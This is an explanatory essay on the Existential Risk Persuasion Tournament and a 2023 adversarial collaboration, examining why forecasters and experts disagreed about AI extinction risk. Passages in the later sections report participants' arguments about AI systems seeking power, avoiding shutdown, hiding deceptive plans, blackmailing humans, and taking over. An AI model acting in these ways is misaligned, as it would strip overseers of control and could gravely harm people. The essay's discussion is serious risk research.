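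The journal version is Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. *Deep Analysis* found that it kept the medians and bootstrapped intervals and added no new inference or measures of dependence. It added a data availability statement, with links to replication files, and a discussion of whether more anonymity would have helped participants change their minds. It also confirms the drop-out figures and that the relevant analyses include people who left early. *Deep Analysis* found no formal test of whether these departures biased the results.

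## Why did four months of argument change so few forecasts?

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, recalls that the institute's researchers expected participants to update on each other's arguments and end up with similar probabilities. But on the most divisive questions, such as extinction from AI by 2100, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

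### How far the forecasts moved

Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the medians for extinction from AI by 2100 at the start and end of the tournament.

| | First stage | End of tournament |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.62 |
| Ratio | 12 | 8 |

The difference halved in percentage points, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Karger also mentioned some convergence on extinction from AI by 2050 and on extinction from all causes. He saw very little convergence on the short-run questions and some other long-run risks. Overall, he called persuasion "largely a wash". The narrowing on AI is statistically significant (p < 0.05) if we treat the forecasts as independent, but he put little weight on this because so much else was going on.

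Both medians fell, which moved the superforecasters slightly away from the experts. The gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell further. Karger suggested that the superforecasters may have persuaded the experts, or that the news at the time may have reassured them, because people were paying more attention to AI safety.

The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, even though the organisers did not let teams discuss that question. We therefore can't assume that the smaller changes in the AI forecasts came from argument.

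The experts' median could also halve even though, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported, few participants changed their minds. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%. If the one who said 10% switches to 2%, the median drops from 6% to 3%, although the other four kept their answers.

The institute found little change in forecasts even among the most active participants. About half the experts left early and so couldn't revise their forecasts, but if that were the main reason for the lack of change, the people who stayed and argued should have changed theirs a good deal more.

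### Why agreement might be expected

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) lists the conditions. The people must update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and start from identical priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. Their rationality and their current probabilities must also be common knowledge, which means that each person knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the people have seen different evidence and don't share it.

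Suppose, for example, that Gita and Hugo both start with a 1% probability of some disaster, or odds of 1 to 99. Gita finds evidence that is six times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not, which raises her probability to 5.7%. Hugo finds separate evidence that is half as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not, which lowers his to 0.5%. They then tell each other their probabilities. Hugo knows that Gita started at 1%, so he can work out that her evidence multiplied her odds by six, and she can work out that his evidence halved his. Both multiply the original odds by 6 × ½ = 3 and arrive at 2.9%.

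To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between them, and let q be Gita's probability of the disaster. Her possible observations divide C into separate cases, and her probability must be q in every case, or Hugo could not be sure of it. The probability of the disaster given C is an average over these cases, so it is also q. The same argument applies to Hugo's probability, r. Because they have the same prior, the probability of the disaster given C is the same for both, so q equals r.

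The XPT's AI experts started at 6% and its superforecasters at 0.5%, almost exactly the same as Gita's and Hugo's estimates before they spoke. Hugo then raised his estimate nearly sixfold, while the superforecasters lowered theirs.

### Which conditions failed

Participants could see their teammates' forecasts, but the forecasts were not fully common knowledge. In their 2025 journal paper, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that making everyone's honest probabilities common knowledge is hard.

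Participants also couldn't assume that the others were reasoning well. One remembered teammates who said an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A forecaster who reads such answers has good reason to give less weight to the views of the person who wrote them.

The assumption of identical priors is the most doubtful, and Bostrom and colleagues single it out as problematic. Karger suggested that a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is might explain why people who worried about one risk tended to worry about the others. If so, the participants started with different priors, and rational people with different priors can share all their evidence and still disagree.

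Suppose Gita now starts at 5% and Hugo at 0.1%, and both see the same reassuring evidence, which halves the odds. Gita falls to 2.6% and Hugo to 0.05%. The difference has shrunk from 4.9 percentage points to 2.5, but Gita's estimate is still about 50 times Hugo's, and neither has persuaded the other. The AI forecasts changed similarly, though their ratio also shrank somewhat. Good news that reached both groups could therefore explain much of the narrowing in percentage points.

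Some participants may also have taken the other side's view into account before the tournament began. The organisers' background material on AI listed earlier estimates, several of them 5%. A superforecaster who read these and answered 0.5% had already decided how much weight to give them, and would learn little from meeting an expert who said 6%.

### Looking for confirmation

Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if participants were boundedly rational, with limited time and attention, and used shortcuts such as looking for evidence that supported what they already thought. Forecasters who do this risk embarrassment on a question about next year, but run almost no such risk on a question about 2100.

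The paper offers two pieces of evidence. Strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts of 45 shorter-term indicators by the participants most and least worried about AI, and found surprisingly high agreement. This fits the idea that people are more careful when someone will soon check their answers.

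But honest forecasters with different priors could produce the same pattern. Suppose a sceptic expects some measure of AI ability to rise every year by 40% of today's level, while a worried forecaster expects it to grow by 35% a year, compounded. They expect it to be 1.80 and 1.82 times today's level after two years, and 9 and about 400 times after 20 years. Each has applied one consistent view, and their forecasts differ substantially only in the long run. Karger made a similar point when he told Rodriguez and Harris that the beginning of an exponential curve is very hard to distinguish from a flat line.

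The two sides also had little to learn from events, because their short-run forecasts were similar. If a result is 70% likely on the worried forecaster's view and 65% likely on the sceptic's, seeing it should multiply the odds in favour of the worried view by only 0.70/0.65, or about 1.08. Morris concludes that at least some of the short-run questions failed as early warnings of existential risk. Even perfectly rational participants would have had little reason to change their long-run forecasts because of those questions.

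The overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence of bias, because someone with an unusual prior can still know that it is unusual. But these overestimates could also arise without bias, because a forecaster who knows little about the other participants can reasonably treat her own opinion as a clue to theirs. A worried forecaster would then guess too high and an unworried one too low. This explanation becomes weaker as she reads more of her teammates' forecasts.

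Both pieces of evidence concern the people who were worried about AI, but we also need to explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts. A superforecaster who looked only for reassuring evidence would be harder to catch, because a forecast of 0.1% when the evidence supports 1% is off by a factor of ten but by less than one percentage point.

A better test would examine how participants responded to arguments they disliked. They wrote more than five million words of reasoning and discussion, which the institute planned to analyse for links between types of argument and accuracy. Researchers could also check whether participants replied to the strongest opposing arguments or only the weakest, and whether this differed between questions about 2024 and questions about 2100.

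### Too many questions and uneven effort

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, gave a more practical explanation in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. He wrote that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. (The institute's total of 172 is probably higher because it counts different dates separately.) The organisers asked him to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged him to look at more. He would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

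The minimum commitment of three hours a week came to 36 to 48 hours. Divided evenly among 59 questions, that is 37 to 49 minutes each for reading, forecasting, writing and arguing. Even with only 15 questions, it is about two and a half to three hours each, which is not long to overturn a settled view of where AI is heading.

But more weeks might not have helped. McCluskey thought the persuasion stages dragged on for nearly three months, with little productive discussion after the first couple of weeks.

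The slow written threads were another obstacle. One participant had had many conversations in which both people changed their minds, but could not recall one in a comment thread. Karger accepted that the format may have been at fault. The organisers had not required video calls, and when two participants were stuck, nobody stepped in to help them find the source of their disagreement.

Effort varied widely. One participant estimated that only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and another gave up during the first team stage because nobody, himself included, had started a discussion. But one superforecaster remembered several teammates writing detailed, well-supported rationales, and thought there had been plenty of discussion of AI but that it hadn't changed people's minds.

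Low effort would explain why inactive participants kept their original forecasts, but the most active participants hardly changed theirs either. They may have been open to persuasion but had too few good opponents who wrote out their arguments.

The payments may have done little to encourage participants to change their forecasts. The organisers gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful, but a participant who changed from 0.4% to 3% after hearing a good argument earned nothing extra for doing so.

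### Unpersuasive arguments and team loyalty

Some of the arguments were poor. Karger described experts who said they based their forecasts on Ord's book, and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. These exchanges made no progress. He also saw better ones, in which one person pointed out a fact that another had missed, and the other revised their forecast.

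McCluskey found that many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a man who was mystified by how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes. The man began to think the problem might be solvable, but he probably had other objections that they never discussed.

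Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that many participants had not heard the arguments about extinction from AI before. He doubted that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was enough for even a smart person to absorb them. A later survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gives this some support, as the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

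But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the survey doesn't show that reading causes worry. If unfamiliarity had kept the superforecasters' estimates low, we would expect months of exposure to raise them at least a little, but their median fell. The sceptics weren't all new to the subject, either. One superforecaster with a doctorate in machine learning still thought extinction very unlikely, partly because society adopts new technology slowly and humans are hard to wipe out.

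Both sides complained about ignorance. Another participant thought most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with substantial criticisms of their view. McCluskey saw little sign that either group knew much about AI that he didn't already know. He wondered whether most of the changes during the tournament came from uninformed people influencing one another.

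Some experts may have had good arguments about biological risks that they could not share. One thought that advances in synthetic biology had made mass killing easier, and partly blamed the rules against sharing hazardous information for the failure to convince superforecasters.

Team loyalty may also have made both groups stubborn, as one participant suspected. This is plausible because the groups worked separately before they met. But every participant went through the stages in the same order, so there is no comparison group. The organisers could test the idea by randomly assigning some people to mixed teams from the start.

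Morris describes plans for a stricter debate, in which each side would have to show that it fully understood an argument before rebutting it. One way would be to pass an "ideological Turing test" by stating an opponent's view well enough to be mistaken for someone who holds it. Both sides would also agree in advance which short-run results would change their long-run forecasts. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a more structured debate on AI that the institute had already tried in 2023. Karger saw very little convergence there either, so the XPT's format is unlikely to be the main reason the two sides failed to agree.

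## What do the two sides disagree about when they argue about AI?

Superforecasters expected dangerous AI to arrive later than experts did, as the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 suggested. In a follow-up survey to the XPT, participants estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 if human-level AI exists by 2070, which helps show how much this difference in timing matters. Hadshar gives the medians. The unconditional figures differ from the main results because only some participants took the survey.

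| | No assumption | Assuming human-level AI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |

Both groups raised their forecasts a lot. The experts' median went from nine times the superforecasters' to six times, but the gap between the two medians grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

We can use these figures to estimate how much of the gap comes from timing. The chance of extinction from AI must be at least the chance of human-level AI by 2070 multiplied by the chance of extinction if it arrives. The superforecasters' figures therefore imply at most a 22.5% chance of human-level AI by 2070 (0.225% divided by 1%), and the experts' figures imply at most 33% (2% divided by 6%). If both groups were at these limits, timing would account for a factor of 1.5 in the nine-fold gap, and beliefs about what happens after human-level AI arrives would account for a factor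 of six. This rough split suggests that timing was the smaller part of the disagreement.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for the rest of the explanation in its structured debate on AI, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the debate, in which 22 people took part during April and May 2023. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), was published in *Risk Analysis*.

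The skeptic group had eleven members, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the XPT and had written good rationales. The concerned group also had eleven members, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The size of the gap between the groups was therefore a result of how their members were chosen.

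The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The organisers tried to fix several weaknesses of the XPT. They paid participants by the hour and concentrated on one subject. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

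| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptic group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave the policy response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take notice. Only one of the six mentioned learning more about a point in the debate, the rate at which other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

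Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups had not understood each other, they expected different events by 2030, they expected different events in the longer run, or they had different worldviews that went beyond AI.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups mentioned, for example, that killing every human is hard and that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI reliably share human aims (the alignment problem). Most people in both groups were also satisfied with their opponents.

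Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary, but strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because it is easier to summarise a view than to see why someone finds it convincing. One reader noticed that the skeptics' list left out the argument that humanity survives only if many things go right, which was at the top of the concerned group's own list.

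Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also argued about the choice of skeptics. One pointed out that failing to persuade people chosen for their disagreement is much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters chosen at random. Another replied that the XPT had not chosen superforecasters for their views on AI, and they weren't persuaded either. But those superforecasters spent far less time on AI, so neither study shows what a typical superforecaster would think after 80 hours on the subject.

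This lack of persuasion is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 other adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None thought the results had favoured their opponents more. All the projects were finished or nearly finished, so the sample probably leaves out the worst failures.

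By this loose standard, the AI project looks fairly normal, since half of its participants moved at least slightly towards the other side. But the scholars in the other projects had usually run new experiments together. The participants in the AI debate had only arguments and the news, and no experiment could show them what would happen by 2100.

### How much is a crux worth?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated how likely an event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

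A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal the current forecast: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If it didn't, the person would already expect their forecast to move in a particular direction, and should change it now.

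The value of information measures how much uncertainty the answer should remove on average. The uncertainty in a forecast of p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty, H, is 1 for a forecast of 50% and 0 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. In the example, it starts at H(25%) = 0.811. It falls to 0.335 if the event happens and rises to 0.878 if it doesn't, so the average is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769. The value of information is the difference, 0.811 − 0.769 = 0.042. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.811, so the crux provides about 5% as much information as that.

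The median concerned participant's best question had roughly this value. For the median skeptic, the best question was worth almost 10% of a crystal ball. These figures are probably too high, because the highest of more than thirty quick guesses tends to be an overestimate. No question due by 2030 had a median value above 2.5% in either group.

The most valuable question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs. For the skeptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. If people whose reasoning they trusted changed their minds, there would probably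 be new evidence that would persuade participants too, so they probably didn't mean that they would simply copy their peers.

The two groups' other top questions also differed. The concerned group's were about war between major powers and progress on alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seizing power or resources. Some familiar topics, such as whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, had no value for the median person in either group. Many participants thought such growth could happen for ordinary reasons and saw no clear link to AI risk.

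Quick conditional forecasts are also unreliable. One question was about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would have raised the chance of catastrophe to 37% if this happened. After an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's original forecast.

### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

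The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this was 25% likely, and the median skeptic thought it was 1% likely.

Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant and ranked the 121 pairs by how much of their disagreement a crux should remove. The middle pair was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases).

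| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought the finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into one probability of about 22%. With that probability as the weight, the average gap after 2030 is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On their own logarithmic measure, disagreement falls by 5.35%, which they convert to 1.2 points.

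The expected gap shrinks so little partly because of how it is calculated. Yael thinks the finding is 31.5% likely, and Yael's two possible forecasts, weighted by that probability, average to 22.9%. Blake's forecast hardly changes either way. If Blake also thought the finding was 31.5% likely, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. It shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely, which gives more weight to the outcome that would lower Yael's forecast. The actual gap in 2030 could widen or narrow by much more than one point.

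Two people would have a much better crux if they agreed on what an event would mean for the risk but disagreed about how likely it was. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so finding out whether it happens would remove nearly all their disagreement.

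The participants didn't find a question like this. They disagreed strongly about the chance of explosive growth, which they defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43%, the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But if such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about a catastrophe by 2100, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change. Some thought it would show that AI was dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI.

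Even the METR question had this problem. A few concerned participants would find the result reassuring, because it would show that testers could catch dangerous abilities in time. One skeptic objected that an AI might have only weak forms of these abilities and never use them to hurt anyone.

A low forecast also limits how much a skeptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. 2030 may also be too early to learn much about the risk by 2100.

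### Better questions from conditional trees

The participants may also have missed better questions. The institute tried a more systematic way to find them in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, asking each for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Interviewers then asked about later events in the same way, which produced question trees like those in the 2022 proposal.

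The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters to judge them. They then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones had nine times the average value of the platform ones.

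The most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether AI systems would take over administrative powers, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. On average, knowing the answer was worth 3.55% as much as knowing for certain whether extinction would happen. The most informative question from the forecasting platforms, regardless of when it resolved, was worth 0.28%. Popular questions about AI may therefore be poor guides to extinction risk, although the platforms don't choose them for that purpose.

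McCaslin and colleagues also found some evidence that superforecasters cared most about concrete harms from AI, while experts gave more weight to progress on alignment. But all the experts were very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, so the difference could come from their views on risk rather than their expertise. The comparison also measured how much superforecasters would learn from the questions, and did not show that the questions would bring the two sides together.

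### Similar fears on different timescales

The groups in the 2023 collaboration agreed more about the arrival of powerful AI than about its consequences. They defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic thought it had a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant thought it had an 88% chance.

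The two groups gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never". The skeptics thought some important tasks would still need people, much as self-driving cars handle most situations but struggle with the rest. They also expected robots to lag behind, because physical skills that humans find easy are often hard for machines. They thought useful training data might run out, or people might choose not to use AI widely. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, against 4% for the concerned group.

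Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned group | Skeptic group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
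| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less when asked about longer periods and a broader set of outcomes. The skeptics expected much of the danger to come after 2100, so asking only about the period before then makes them look more optimistic than they are.

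But the totals combine extinction with much milder outcomes, so the two groups may have been worried about different things. Participants gave separate figures for different outcomes before 2100. The concerned group put the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction at 12%, and the skeptics put it at 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to people misusing AI in a way that greatly reduced well-being.

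### Did the definition leave out most AI takeovers?

Ryan, a reader of the institute's summary, thought the definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the cases he feared. He expected that an AI that took over would probably keep some humans alive and that the economy would grow very fast. Humans could permanently lose control of their future even if the population never fell below a million and output never fell below $1 trillion. AI might take control without violence by gaining legal rights, earning most of the world's wealth and gradually becoming more powerful than any government.

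The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, which includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential. But it had struggled to write one that judges could apply, and advisers who were worried about AI thought extinction and permanent collapse covered enough of the risk. It had also asked for the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant gave 32%, and the median skeptic gave 1%. The institute took this to mean that most of the debate would be the same for somewhat less extreme outcomes, but it welcomed Ryan's suggestions for future questions about AI taking control.

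The question about deaths partly answers the objection, because it covers a violent takeover that leaves survivors, and the groups are still 31 percentage points apart on it. It doesn't cover a peaceful takeover. The survey's question about AI displacing humans came closer, but it also counted cases in which people happily handed decisions to AI, so we don't know how far apart the groups were on losing control without mass death. But Ryan's ratio can't apply to everyone. If the definition covered only a quarter of the risk, anyone who gave the outcomes it covers a 25% chance would have to think some kind of catastrophe was certain.

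### Would an advanced AI kill everyone?

Much of the argument was about what goals an advanced AI would have. The skeptics thought it could have any of a huge number of goals, and saw no reason to expect one that required killing people. They thought it might be indifferent to us. One skeptic pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth.

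The concerned group replied that an AI could kill people without being hostile to them. They relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different AIs may all try to gain power and avoid being shut down, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. One participant imagined an AI whose only aim was to add money to a bank account. It might keep people alive while they were useful, then stop providing for them. Humanity could also die out as a side effect if AI used the Earth's resources for something else.

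The skeptics accepted that this could happen but doubted it was likely, because in 2023 they had seen no real examples. They also argued that lying and violence have drawbacks. A deceptive AI would have to put effort into hiding its plans, so it might perform worse than an honest one and people might catch it. Some thought AI would pick up human values because it learns from human writing.

A concerned participant, Stella, objected that an AI could learn to imitate people without thinking as they do, and then behave very differently in an unfamiliar situation. Stella also thought that making most AIs safe would not be enough, because someone would eventually build one with an unlimited goal, and AIs kept safe by strict limits on what they could do might be unable to stop it.

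They also argued over whether an AI could kill everyone. The skeptics stressed that people live in many remote places, and that an AI would need much better robots to reach them. The concerned group thought an AI could pay or blackmail humans to act for it. One of them argued that an AI willing to kill 60% of humanity probably wouldn't make a special effort to spare the rest.

As in the XPT, the two groups disagreed less about this than about whether AI would kill huge numbers of people at all. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe was about 63% of its median for the death of 60% of humanity. For the skeptics, the figure was 12%. These ratios differ by a factor of five, while the groups' medians for the deaths themselves differ by a factor of 32.

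The skeptics also expected governments and companies to act once AI began to cause serious harm. The concerned group feared that competition would push companies to take risks, and that an AI much more capable than people might give little warning. This was one of the few subjects where events changed anyone's forecast during the project. Yet concerned participants had often expected new policies to change their forecasts little, so their answers about possible cruxes did not always predict how they would react.

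### Where each side starts

Both sides thought that long chains of events are unlikely, but they applied this idea to different outcomes. Skeptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If four things must all go wrong and each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Concerned participants listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive. If four things must all go right and each has a 93% chance, the chance of survival is 0.93⁴, or about 75%, which leaves a risk of about 25%. These inputs are made up, but the results are close to the two groups' starting forecasts.

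Both calculations are valid in themselves. The skeptics' estimate is too low if there are other routes to extinction, or if one failure makes the next more likely and they don't account for it. The concerned group's estimate is too high if humanity could survive without one of the items on the list. The result therefore depends heavily on which list people choose, and that choice depends on what they think will happen by default.

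The groups also cited different precedents. The skeptics pointed out that society usually changes slowly and that people have often overestimated the effects of new technology. The concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both groups could agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was that humanity would die out, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much smarter.

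Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups had different worldviews, and that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. This is plausible, but they observed it only in a debate about AI. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group might rely on such arguments only for AI, and so could be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, whatever kind of argument they usually prefer. Rosenberg and colleagues want to find out whether the difference appears in debates on other subjects, and whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast better or worse.

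## Which group has forecast better so far, and does that settle whom to believe?

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its first scores for the XPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These questions covered subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, with experts scored only on questions in their own fields.

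The institute found that the most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average.) If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time.

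Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Some of that gap is probably due to effort, since the public hadn't spent months discussing the questions.

But individual participants failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, which are to assume that nothing will change or to extend the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Suppose an attack has a 3% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 3% is exactly right, but if there is no attack, her Brier score is 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018, while the no-change rule gets a perfect 0. The rule will score better 97% of the time, although over enough questions its rare failures would give it a worse average score. A run of questions without disasters is therefore poor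 evidence of who would foresee one, and on human extinction the no-change rule would score perfectly until extinction happened.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right group. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend.

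### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

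| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

AI experts and superforecasters had also both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks such as MATH in an earlier experiment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this experiment, in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023.

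Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

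In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The climate experts' errors don't discredit the AI experts, but they do count against the idea that superforecasters are simply too slow to believe in new technology.

Superforecasters don't always expect less change than experts, either. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

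### A Millennium Prize Problem, sooner than expected

AI has since gone far beyond Olympiad problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

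The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared a day later and certifies that the proof is correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it.

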